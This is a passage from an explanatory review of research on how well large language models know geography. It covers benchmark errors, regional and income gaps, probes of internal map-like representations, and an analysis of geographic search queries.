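Smith and colleagues also mention research on "knowledge overshadowing", in which common facts suppress the recall of rarer, related ones. Places that share a name are an obvious example. One GPSBench question asked GPT-4.1 which of five places was the geographic outlier: Hunts Cross, Atkarsk, Moskovskiy, Challans or Rye. The model treated Rye as the town in southern England and answered Atkarsk, which is in Russia. Truong and colleagues explain that the correct answer was Rye, because the question meant the one in the Australian state of Victoria.

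Atkarsk would have been correct if the question had meant Rye in England. The model apparently located the other four places fairly accurately, and its only mistake was choosing the wrong Rye.

The researchers seem to have mixed up two Ryes themselves. They put the correct Rye 5,657 km from the average position of the five places. That distance fits Rye in New York, while the Australian town would be about 13,000 km away. The model's mistake is the same either way.

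Models rarely make this mistake when the question shows that there are several candidates. When GPSBench listed four cities of the same name as options, accuracy was at least 97% in every region with enough data. The mistake about Rye therefore comes from defaulting to the famous place when the question doesn't specify which one is meant. This default is usually sensible, since most people who ask about Paris don't mean the one in Texas, but it makes models less useful to people who live in the lesser-known places called Rye. A single example can't show how often this happens, but many cities share names. Truong and colleagues found 847 names that each belong to at least four cities.

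### Regions

The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models by region, in per cent, on two GPSBench tasks that require knowledge of places and one that requires only arithmetic.

| Region | City at given coordinates | Direction between named cities | Distance between given coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 14.7 | 48.1 | 78.9 |
| Western Europe | 11.0 | 53.7 | 80.6 |
| Eastern Europe | 8.3 | 59.7 | 76.4 |
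| Oceania | 8.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| South America | 6.7 | 55.4 | 79.0 |
| South-East Asia | 5.9 | 53.1 | 77.7 |
| Middle East | 5.0 | 53.4 | 83.3 |
| Africa | 4.5 | 55.8 | 78.1 |
| East Asia | 3.8 | 44.6 | 78.2 |
| South Asia | 2.6 | 56.5 | 77.4 |

Models named the exact city almost six times as often in North America as in South Asia, but calculated distances about equally well everywhere. This is what one would expect if the gap came from missing facts. (Bearings varied more, from 62% in East Asia to 79% in Africa, but not in a way that favoured rich regions.)

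The middle column doesn't fit this pattern as well. Judging the direction between two named cities also requires knowing where they are, yet North America came second to last and South Asia tied for second. Models may know roughly where South Asian cities are, but not well enough to name one from its coordinates. South Asia also has many towns close together, so a model that is 20 km off is more likely to name the wrong one. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong because GeoNames doesn't always list every English spelling of an Indian or Chinese name.

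Truong and colleagues also report that models scored 75.8% on North America and 59.6% on East Asia across all eight knowledge tasks, a gap of 16 percentage points. This overstates the difference in knowledge, because if each task counts equally, their figures average 67.0% and 62.9%, a gap of four points. The rest of the gap must come from the mix of questions. A larger share of the North American questions may have been easy, such as those about cities called Springfield.

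*Biased Geolocation in LLMs* (Stillman and Kruspe, 2025) tested knowledge of countries instead of cities. For each of 177 countries, the study picked 20 random points on land and asked four small or medium-sized models which country each point was in. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of 20.

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
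| Llama 3, 8 billion | 3.3 | 7.9 | 13.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 5.8 |

Every model scored lowest on Africa, even though African countries are generally larger than European ones, so a rough idea of the location should more often be enough to identify the country. One possible reason is that a random point in Africa may well be in the Sahara or a rainforest, far from anything people write about, while most of Europe is near a town.

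The models usually got the continent right. On average, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 named an African country for 15.7 of the 20 African points, but it overused a few answers, especially South Africa and Mozambique. Similarly, GPT-4.1 tended to name a larger city near the correct one. The models almost never replied "not available", although they had that option.

In a second experiment, the models planned a trip around the world from each country. Llama 2 and Phi-3-mini planned their shortest trips from African countries, and kept more of the stops on that continent. The larger Llama 3 planned trips of about the right length from any starting point, despite its poor performance on the first task.

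### Countries and incomes

WorldBench, a test of national statistics by Moayeri and colleagues, is the standard evidence that models know more about some countries than others, though the models it tested all date from 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank's "North America" contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, but the error for sub-Saharan Africa is also about one and a half times that for Europe and Central Asia.

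Errors also rose steadily as national income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest errors were all low-income.

Some of this gap arises because the answers for rich countries are easier to guess. One of the 11 statistics, the share of people with access to electricity, is 100% in nearly every rich country, so a model can answer correctly for Denmark without having learned its figure. The share varies widely across sub-Saharan Africa, so a model needs to have learned each country's figure to answer reliably.

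Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the availability of training data plays a large role, but they didn't measure it. Error was only weakly related to a country's population or the size of its economy, which is evidence against the simple theory that models answer better about bigger countries because more is written about them. Error was more strongly correlated with output per worker (−0.40). The World Bank publishes these statistics for nearly all countries, and models sometimes cited it while giving false numbers, so the figures for poor countries were probably in the training data. But they may have appeared only once or twice, compared with hundreds of times for France's figures.

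If missing facts cause the gap, looking them up should close it. Web search nearly did so for one model, from the company Cohere. Moayeri and colleagues found that the model's average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231 with search, and the difference between the income groups with the highest and lowest error fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

By contrast, MultiGlobeQA (Böckling and colleagues) found only small differences between high-income and low-income regions after adjusting for the types of question in each. Without help, eight of the nine models did better on high-income regions. Across all nine, the differences ranged from −0.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B to +5.8 for Gemini 3 Flash. On the full set of questions, which is about eight times larger, only six of the nine did better on high-income regions, by 1.1 to 4.2 points.

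When the researchers supplied the facts, the gap still favoured high-income regions for all nine models, by 2.3 to 9.0 points, and it widened for every model except Gemini. The supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income regions, because the databases contain more about them, so the models may have had better evidence. This result reflects the databases and the models' use of them more than what the models remember.

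### Why some tests find no gap

Some tests find no disadvantage for Africa. In 2023, Roberts and colleagues saw no consistent difference between continents in GPT-4's estimates of distances, though their samples were small. *Measuring Geographic Diversity of Foundation Models with a Natural Language--based Geo-guessing Experiment* tested whether GPT-4 could name places, including 981 World Heritage Sites, from encyclopedia summaries with the names blanked out. GPT-4 named 40% of the World Heritage Sites in Africa and 36% of those in Europe and North America. The highest share was 41%, in Latin America and the Caribbean, and the lowest was 28%, in the Arab states.

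The choice of places probably explains much of this. World Heritage Sites have an international listing and an encyclopedia article wherever they are, so a test limited to them leaves out the obscure places where coverage differs most. The summaries also contain clues. The ranking wasn't stable, since Latin America came last instead of first with a version of GPT-4 that could also process images.

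Differences between countries were much larger in this test, from 50% in France to 7% in Chile. The paper suggests that gaps between larger areas are smaller. That is partly because averages over fewer sites vary more. Chile's 7%, for example, could be one correct answer out of 14.

The measured gap also depends on how difficult the test is. In Smith and colleagues' formula, a tenfold difference in coverage changes a score by about 0.11 when the score is near 0.5, but by only about 0.02 when it is near 0.05 or 0.95. If the same is true of places, very easy and very hard tests will both show little of the gap. Choosing between four Springfields is too easy to show much difference. MultiGlobeQA without help is too hard, and between 63% and 91% of each model's correct answers were to yes/no questions, many of which a model could get right by guessing.

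Sampling can even reverse a result. In the smaller set of MultiGlobeQA questions, models mostly did better on densely populated regions than on sparse ones. In the full set, the eight open-weight models all did slightly worse on the dense regions without help. An overall score can also hide regional gaps. *ListQA* (2026), which tests models on factual questions whose answers are lists, finds the worst results for Africa and Asia, but 78% of its questions concern North America, so those regions barely affect the total. Its models did best on South America, which a ranking by wealth wouldn't predict.

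Gaps in gazetteers and map databases can make models seem to know more or less about a place than they do. Truong and colleagues took only 9.4% of their distinct locations from Africa, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people. GeoNames covers urban areas more fully than rural ones, and their test left out places with fewer than 15,000 people. If the African towns in a gazetteer are mostly the better-known ones, the test overstates what models know about Africa. But if a map database is missing half the clinics in a district, a model that gives the true number is marked wrong. Such errors in the reference data are probably more common in poorer regions.

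### Biased ratings are a different problem

A model can also be unfair to a place without getting any fact about it wrong. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) had models rate places on sensitive, subjective topics, including the attractiveness, morality and intelligence of their residents. The models tended to give lower ratings to poorer places, including most of Africa. The rank correlation between the ratings and a measure of socioeconomic conditions was as high as 0.70, where 1 would mean that both put the places in the same order. The bias was considerably stronger in some models than in others.

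These morality ratings can't count as errors of recall, because there is no correct rating of a town to recall. They are prejudices that a model presumably picked up from its training text, and a model with perfect knowledge of African geography could still have them. More hostile text about a place might even make them worse.

The two problems could still overlap. A model that doesn't know a poor country's unemployment rate might guess a figure that fits a stereotype. WorldBench can't show whether this happens, because it records the size of each error but not whether the model's figure was too high or too low.

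### Do larger or newer models narrow the gap?

Larger models know more about rare topics, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap. Smith and colleagues' formula predicts that it first widens. Take one topic with 100,000 published works and another with 100:

| Parameters | Well-covered topic | Rare topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 70 billion | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
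| 405 billion | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10 trillion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest model used to fit the formula has 405 billion parameters. But the pattern makes sense, because a small model knows little about either topic, a medium-sized one learns the well-covered topic first, and a larger one catches up on the rare topic only when it has little left to learn about the other. This could be why Gemini 3 Flash, which tied for the best score on MultiGlobeQA without help, also had the largest income gap.

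DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and had the highest score in the study, may be close to the catching-up stage. Across the 24 topics, its scores had almost no correlation with coverage. It still scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, compared with 0.90 on climate change, although each score rests on just ten references. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than a million trillion parameters to match people on rare questions. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that increasing size alone is an inefficient way for models to learn obscure facts.

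There is less evidence about places themselves. *ListQA* found that Africa and Asia were at a disadvantage across model families and sizes. In Stillman and Kruspe's test, the larger Llama 3 did worse than the smaller one on every continent, perhaps because of the prompt or because they ran the larger model at reduced numerical precision. GPSBench shows larger models naming more cities, but its regional results are averages over all 14 models, so they can't show whether the gap is smaller for the best ones.

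The most relevant evidence for the models of late 2026 comes from Choudhary and colleagues, who compared four American cities and found that errors were generally larger in the two Indiana cities. Evidently, models don't have good information about a place just because it is in the United States. No comparable test of these models exists for Africa or South Asia.

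## Do models hold a map of the world inside, or only associations between words?

Writers mention nearby cities together more often than distant ones, and this pattern alone is enough to produce a crude map. Language models learn from the same kind of pattern, so their word associations may contain a map. Researchers can calculate the approximate coordinates of places from the numbers inside a model, but it is far less clear how much the model relies on those numbers when it answers.

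### A map from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to locate 50 large American cities using only samples of three newspapers. They recorded which words appeared in which paragraphs and compressed each city's record to 300 numbers, so that two cities counted as similar if they appeared among similar words. They then arranged the cities in two dimensions, with similar cities close together.

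The positions on the sheet correlated with the real ones. For the *Wall Street Journal*, the correlation was 0.61 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, and for the other two newspapers it ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions had correlations of 0.81 and 0.83. The newspaper maps were far less accurate than the students' map, but better than chance. They were generally most accurate for the cities the newspapers mentioned most.

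Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which could have produced the effect. So the researchers repeated the experiment with a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names appeared within five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.32.

A map of this kind contains only relative positions. Turning it upside down changes none of the distances, so someone has to compare it with a real map to find out which way is north.

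### Reading coordinates from a model's activations

When a language model reads a place name, each of its layers turns the name into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple regression that tries to calculate a quantity, such as latitude, from this list. Truong and colleagues looked for memorised coordinates from the outside, by altering digits in their questions, whereas a probe examines the model's internal state directly. Training and testing one takes four steps:

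1. Run the names of many places through the model and save the activations from one layer.
2. Set some of the places aside for testing.
3. For the remaining places, find a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the true latitude. Do the same for longitude.
4. Apply these weights to the places set aside and measure the error.

In mathematical terms, the third step looks for the weights W that minimise

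$$\lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where each row of A holds the activations for one place and each row of Y holds its coordinates. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The language model itself doesn't change.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from the activations of early models, including BERT and GPT-2. The average error was between 2,500 and 5,000 km, often small enough to identify the continent but not much more. Linear probes trained on the true coordinates had errors 36–56% lower than those trained on coordinates shuffled among the cities, so the activations did contain some geographic information.

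Word2Vec, an older and simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did about as well as the early language models. It had the advantage of training on more than 100 billion words of news, compared with about 3 billion for BERT. Still, its result shows that a system learning only from which words appear together can hold about as much geography as those models did.

Later models were far better. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested Meta's Llama 2 models on 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and buildings. They left out places whose English Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, so the results offer little evidence about obscure villages. They also made separate collections of places in the United States and New York City. The table gives R² for places the probe had not seen. An R² of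 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than giving every place the average position.

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

A more flexible, nonlinear probe raised the largest model's world score only to 0.926, so most of the information is available in linear form.

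An R² of 0.911 can still leave large errors. If the longitudes in a test had a standard deviation of 70°, the typical error would be about 21°, or more than 1,600 km at 45° north. The low scores for New York are consistent with models' answers, which usually get the country right but often get the town wrong.

### Is it a map or a list of countries?

A probe can get a high world score even if the model holds no map. Suppose a model stored only which country each place is in. A probe could learn one latitude and longitude for each country from its own training data and put every place at its country's centre. The resulting plot would look much like a world map, although the model held no coordinates.

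Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by training probes with one country left out. For each place, they counted the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true position than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this error was 7% when the probe was trained normally and 16% when the place's country was left out, compared with 50% for random positions. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong spot. This suggests that the model holds a rough arrangement of the world, and that the probe converts it to latitude and longitude.

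The researchers consider this weak evidence, because a model could place a country approximately by storing only that it belongs to a larger region, such as Southern Europe. In New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 26% to 43%, which is not far from random.

### Do models use the information?

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a model may not use the information a probe can read from its activations. Fulman and colleagues saw a similar gap in GPT-4's answers, where the model could state the coordinates of cities but didn't seem to use them to judge directions. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by altering the activations and seeing whether its answers change.

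Gurnee and Tegmark switched off individual neurons in the smallest Llama 2 model. Without one neuron that responds to location, the model became worse at predicting the word "Europe" in sentences such as one about Mount Etna. But they list only the ten passages where losing each neuron hurt predictions most, which is little evidence about its overall importance.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, altered the activations of GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, while it completed sentences saying which country a city is in. They used a probe, which estimates a city's coordinates from the activations for its name, to decide how to change those activations. Moving the estimate away from the true coordinates cut accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, and Chen and colleagues suspect this is because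 the model was already doing about as well as it could. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the experiment as weakening or strengthening the match between the model's internal structure and the real world.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the large drop. Steps away from the truth, unlike steps towards it, have no natural end point, so the changes may have pushed the activations far outside their normal range and disrupted the model more generally. Random changes had no effect in a related experiment, but the paper doesn't report that check for sentence completion. Naming a country is also a poor test of whether a model uses a map, because a model that stored only country membership would have shown the same drop if that information were destroyed.

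In another experiment, they changed the activations for Tokyo so that the probe decoded them as Buenos Aires, then passed the result to a separate program trained to identify countries from GPT-Neo's final layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not enough to change the program's answer.

The clearest success of this kind involves imaginary scenes rather than real places. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers shifted an object's position in a model's activations and asked the model where the object was. It gave the new position in all 100 cases for each of "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", and in 5 for "behind". A similar test for geography would move Reno east of San Diego in a model's activations and check whether the directions it gives change to match.

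Geographic information may be harder to alter because it is spread across the network. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 place names, in which researchers copied activations from one prompt into the processing of another. In the preliminary results, this had a weaker and more diffuse effect for the words "miles from" than for the preceding number, which suggests the network doesn't handle distance from a place in a single spot.

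### How associations can turn into a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation of why linear probes work. They assume that how often two places appear together, once you allow for how often each appears overall, depends only on the distance between them:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,\tilde{C}(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

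Here P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two names, P_ij is the frequency with which they appear together, and C̃ is some function of distance. Under this assumption, the researchers prove that a simple word model like Word2Vec represents positions as a set of waves. A long wave that rises from one end of a continent to the other gives a rough position, and shorter waves add detail. A linear probe can then recover the position by adding the waves in the right proportions. If this is correct, the map comes from the associations, and a model needs no special mechanism for space.

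The theory also suggests how a model could place two towns that no text mentions together. Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence containing two month names, and the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words vary with the time of year. Two villages might likewise end up close together because both appear alongside the same river and market town. However, *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, an earlier study of simple word models, found that traditional models could rebuild a map only if the city names appeared together, though a different design did not have this limit.

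The assumption probably fails at borders in real text, since writers have more reason to mention two cities together if they share a government. A map learned from such text would place cities in the same state or country too close together. That could contribute to mistakes such as putting Reno east of San Diego, though this is speculation.

### A thousand French towns

*Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, April 2026) compared models' answers with their internal states. Decoupes and Guille tested 29 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on France's 1,000 most populous municipalities. They asked in English and French for each town's coordinates, and excluded any version of a model that gave unusable replies for more than a quarter of the towns.

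The best model, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, had a mean error of 87 km. That is poor for towns of this size, especially since many are suburbs of Paris, for which the coordinates of Paris itself would be only 10 or 20 km off. But a few very large errors could account for much of the average.

Missing minus signs again caused some of the large errors. Some Mistral and Llama models failed to give negative longitudes, which would move Brest, at about 4.5° W, some 660 km east into Champagne. A mistake of that size for one town in ten would add 66 km to a model's mean error. *Coordinates from Context* suggests that models may not learn a consistent meaning for the sign because some texts mark western longitudes with a minus sign and others with a "W".

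The scoring program also caused some errors. When replies from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer contained unusual characters, the program sometimes cut coordinates down to whole degrees, which can shift a town's recorded location by more than 100 km.

For the internal test, Decoupes and Guille trained linear probes on 100 of the towns and measured their errors on the other 900. This let them compare small models that couldn't produce usable answers. Every town is in France, so knowing the country doesn't help. Among uncompressed models, probes were generally more accurate for larger models.

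Probes did worst when the prompt was only the town's name, and usually did best when it was a request in French for the town's coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that asking for coordinates made almost no difference. The results may differ because Decoupes and Guille used the last layer, just before the model outputs its next word, where activations may depend more on the question.

**Compressing models to 4 bits consistently made the probes less accurate.** People often compress large models by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from about 140 GB to 35 GB, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values. The 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, which Decoupes and Guille could run only in this form, did no better than uncompressed models with 7 or 14 billion. This supports reduced precision as one possible explanation for Stillman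 and Kruspe's odd result, in which a large Llama model at reduced precision showed less geographic knowledge than a small one. Decoupes and Guille tried only one compression program, and others may do less damage.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a *base* model to follow requests rather than only continue text, had a less consistent effect. Among the larger models, the base versions mostly gave better coordinates, though a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters was an exception. Among models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, only the tuned versions gave usable answers. In the probe test, tuning clearly hurt the Llama models' results but made no significant difference to Qwen or most Mistral models. The researchers can't tell whether the tuned Llama models had lost information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A nonlinear probe could help settle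 this.

The paper recommends the largest model that fits in memory without compression. It also recommends avoiding instruction-tuned models where possible, but this advice is of little use to people who want a chatbot.

### Predicting what is in the next street

If a model has a map, it should be able to infer something about a place it was never trained on from what it learned about the surroundings. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* tests this with location descriptions from Airbnb listings, more than 220,000 each for Los Angeles and London. A typical description places a listing within a five-minute walk of the beach. The researchers divided each city into a grid, withheld all descriptions from a random 20% of the squares, and finetuned three models on the rest.

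They also varied how they gave the model the location. The table shows Gemma4's scores for London. A higher score means the generated descriptions are closer in meaning to the hosts' own.

| How the model received the location | Places seen in training | Withheld squares |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary number for each grid square | 0.564 | 0.522 |
| Geohash code | 0.581 | 0.543 |
| Coordinates written as text | 0.583 | 0.560 |
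| Continuous numerical encoding | 0.568 | 0.562 |

Copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.531 in the withheld squares. Models that received coordinates as text scored higher, so they had learned more than to copy nearby descriptions. Coordinates as text worked best overall for remembering places, while a continuous encoding, which gives nearby points similar numbers, usually worked best for predicting new ones. The difference was often tiny, as it was here.

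The gaps the models filled were also small. A withheld square measured about 1.1 by 1.3 km in London and about half that in each direction in Los Angeles, and most of the surrounding squares were still in the training data. The models may also have drawn on what they already knew about London. Their poor scores before finetuning don't rule this out, because finetuning could have taught them to express that knowledge as well as giving them new facts.

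The generated descriptions were of some practical use when the researchers added them to the training data of a separate program that locates descriptions on a map. With the best set, the true location fell within the program's top 1% of the city's area for 56.0% of London descriptions, up from 55.1%.

### A city that exists only in the training data

*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented city, so the model can't have known anything about it beforehand. The researchers scattered 1,024 places over a 100 by 100 km square and trained a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters on sentences that gave the distance and bearing from one place to another but never mentioned coordinates. The sentences covered 80% of the pairs, and the researchers tested the model on the remaining 20%.

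The model's average error for distances it had never seen was 0.11%, or about 55 m on a distance of 50 km. In 2023, GPT-4's average error for distances between the largest real cities was about 14%. A nonlinear probe could also recover each place's position from the model's activations to within 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km before training. Ordinary text prediction can therefore produce an accurate map from statements about pairs of places alone.

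But the training data were very complete. Each place appeared with about 800 others, although a single distance and bearing from a known place is enough to fix a location. Training on 40% of the pairs raised the error to 2.6%, and each place still appeared with about 400 others. The experiment shows that a model can work out missing distances between well-described places, but not that it can locate a village that appears twice in its training data.

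Roads were harder. Xia and colleagues trained the model further on shortest routes, then took 10,000 routes it had planned correctly and switched the road at one important step. The model then chose a valid next road only 12% of the time, and ended up 27 km from the destination on average. On unaltered routes, a probe could read the model's position to within about 3 km, but the city has a road every kilometre, so that isn't precise enough to identify the road.

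A variation on the distance experiment complicates the use of probes as evidence. Xia and colleagues trained another copy of the model only on questions and answers, using a method that rewards only the answer. Its error on unseen distances was 0.003%, far better than the original's, yet the probe's average error for the positions of places was 23 km. A model can evidently answer accurately without storing a map in the activations a probe uses. This probe used only the last layer's activations for a single place name, so the information may have been in another layer, or the model may have combined it only when it processed both names.

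## What do people actually ask about places?

People who search the web about places mostly want practical information, such as a price, tomorrow's weather or the county a town is in. They rarely ask for coordinates or compass directions, which appear in many tests of language models. This evidence comes from a large collection of Bing queries. Much less is known about what people ask chatbots.

### Finding the geographic queries

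In *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS*, Ilyankou, Cavazzi and Haworth (2026) looked for every geographic query in MS MARCO, a collection of 1.01 million Bing queries. GIS stands for geographic information systems, the software that planners and mapmakers use. The researchers counted a query as geographic if answering it requires geographic knowledge of anything on Earth, so a question about New York's minimum wage counts. Most earlier studies had instead searched for place names or relied on existing labels.

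They worked in four steps:

1. A program converted each query into 384 numbers, so that queries with similar meanings got similar numbers.
2. The researchers picked 5,000 queries covering the whole range of meanings and had a Llama model vote five times on whether each was geographic. One of them then checked and corrected 1,200 of these labels by hand.
3. They trained a classifier on 200 of the checked queries and tested it on another 800.
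4. They retrained it on all 1,200, ran it on the full collection, and had another program group the geographic queries by similarity. They named the groups by hand and merged those that asked the same thing, which left 88 categories.

In the test, the classifier found 352 of the 379 geographic queries and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 421. That gives an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means finding every geographic query and flagging nothing else. In the full collection, it flagged 181,827 queries, or 18.0%, while only 6.17% were labeled "location" in the original data.

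The 18.0% figure may be too high. Most of the million queries aren't geographic, so even a low rate of false alarms produces many mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flagged 26 in every 421 non-geographic queries, about 54,000 of the 181,827 queries it counted as geographic would be mistakes, and the true share would be about 14%. The real error rate is probably lower, because the test contained an unusual number of borderline cases and the final classifier had more training examples. But some mistakes are obvious from the categories, which include 1,045 queries about planets and space and 440 about places in video games ("where do i find quarried stone skyrim").

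Both figures are in line with earlier research. Studies of older search engines, each using a different definition, found shares of 12.7% for Yahoo, 13.4% for AOL and 18.6% for Excite, according to Ilyankou and colleagues.

### Prices, weather and counties

Costs, prices and taxes are by far the largest category, at 15.3% of geographic queries. Administrative questions, such as which county a town belongs to, make up 8.2%, and questions about physical geography, including mountains, rivers and volcanoes, make up 7.9%. The grouping program left 36.2% of the queries unsorted, so the true shares could be higher, and the order could change if most of the unsorted queries belong to a few categories.

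How well a model could answer a query from its weights alone depends on whether the answer stays the same over time. The table sorts some of the categories by whether their answers change, with a query from each.

| Category | Share of geographic queries | Example | Common in geographic tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable facts** | | | |
| US places, mostly their counties | 4.9% | "what county is badger mn in?" | partly |
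| Distances between places | 2.5% | "how far is it from hartford to new london" | yes |
| ZIP codes | 0.6% | "what is burlington,ky zip code" | no |
| Mountains and elevation | 0.5% | "which mountain is the tallest" | yes |
| Latitude and longitude | 0.1% | "latitude is measured from where" | yes |
| **Facts that go out of date** | | | |
| Costs, prices and taxes | 15.3% | "cost of living in turkmenistan" | no |
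| Weather and temperature | 7.7% | "what is the weather in nashville tomorrow" | no |
| Phone and contact numbers | 2.6% | "northampton county tax department pa phone number" | no |
| Opening hours and events | 1.4% | "what day does the garrett pool open" | no |
| **Judgements** | | | |
| University rankings | 0.2% | "is codarts a good school?" | no |
| Best time to visit | 0.1% | "most affordable times to visit hawaii" | no |

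About 30% of all geographic queries fall into the four categories in the table whose answers can go out of date, or into similar ones covering tuition fees, hotels, restaurants, shops, where to buy products and school calendars. Another 34% or so are in categories whose answers mostly change slowly or not at all, such as history, wildlife, languages and the location of places. This division is rough because the categories are mixed. For example, the costs category includes "what is currency in brazil", which a model could safely answer from memory.

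Subjective questions are rarer than Ilyankou and colleagues imply. They write that "transactional, temporal, and subjective queries" dominate their categories, but their three example categories of subjective questions (the two in the table and the origins of foods) contain only 1,228 queries, less than 1% of the total. Some requests for recommendations are presumably in the hotel and restaurant categories, or among the unsorted queries.

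### What the tests leave out

Tests of language models cover distances, elevations, coordinates and populations well, but together these make up just under 5% of the geographic queries. None of the 88 categories is about the direction from one place to another. The latitude and longitude category has 206 queries, and the most typical one, shown in the table, isn't about any particular place. Tests such as GPSBench include questions about which province or country a point is in, but those questions give coordinates, whereas a person who wants to know which county a town is in starts with the town's name.

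The tests are still useful despite this mismatch. Researchers ask for coordinates because the answers are easy to check, and a model that can locate Hartford and New London has some of what it needs to estimate the distance between them. Whether scores on such tests predict accuracy on real queries is a separate question. It also wouldn't make sense to fill a closed-book test with questions about tomorrow's weather, since the weights can't contain the answer. Such a question could only test whether the model admits this, or at least says it is describing the usual weather for the time of year. For prices, a model could give a rough figure and the year it applies to.

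Ilyankou and colleagues recommend sending questions with fixed answers to a database, sending those about weather or opening hours to live sources, and keeping language models for complex or subjective questions. Models would then rarely need to supply the coordinates and distances that researchers test most. They would be left with the questions where Ilyankou and colleagues warn that biases from mostly English-language and Western training data are most likely to show. A model can recommend a time to visit as fluently as it states a ZIP code, so readers can't tell from the tone that the recommendation is an opinion.

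People often don't want a number, even when the answer is a stable fact. *Templates of generic geographic information for answering where-questions* (Hamzei, Winter and Tomko, 2021) examines human-written answers to questions in the Bing collection. The study started from 56,721 questions labelled "location", about 35% of which turned out to concern fictional or other non-geographic places. Of the rest, 13,195 were where-questions.

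One such question was "Where is Putney Bridge?", and the answer was that it crosses the River Thames in west London. This locates the bridge using two places the reader probably knows. It leaves out obvious details, such as the country, and unneeded ones, such as the roads at either end. Hamzei and colleagues point out that coordinates may not be useful to someone without a map. A model that placed the bridge 2 km too far west could still give this answer, so its distance error would be a poor measure of how well it had served the user.

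Other questions have no exact answer even though nothing about the place is changing. Examples from Mai and colleagues include whether San Luis Obispo is part of Southern California, and how many lakes Michigan has, which depends on how large a pond must be to count as a lake. "Near" also means a much shorter distance in a search for restaurants near a hotel than in one for small towns near London. Tests that take their answers from a gazetteer mostly avoid such questions, because each test question needs a single correct answer.

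### Old searches, mostly American

People typed these queries before 2018, when the only way to ask most of them online was to search for a web page. The queries also slant strongly towards North America. Questions about US places make up 4.9% of the geographic queries, while the categories for the geography of Canada, Mexico, Germany, France, Italy and Spain together make up 0.8%. A collection from India or Nigeria would presumably contain far more questions about the places models know least about.

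MS MARCO also excludes queries with "navigational" intent. Ilyankou and colleagues take this to mean that requests for routes and directions are missing, so they call their 18.0% a lower bound. In search engine research, however, a navigational query is usually one meant to reach a particular website, such as "facebook login". If MS MARCO uses the word in this sense, it may not exclude questions about routes, though these could still be rare because people tend to look up routes in a map app.

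Search queries are short, averaging 35 characters, and people usually use each one to look for one thing. Ilyankou and colleagues leave open whether people want the same information from a chatbot. A chatbot user may send a message that requires geographic knowledge without naming the place, because the name appeared earlier in the conversation.

### Is geography the third most common use of chatbots?

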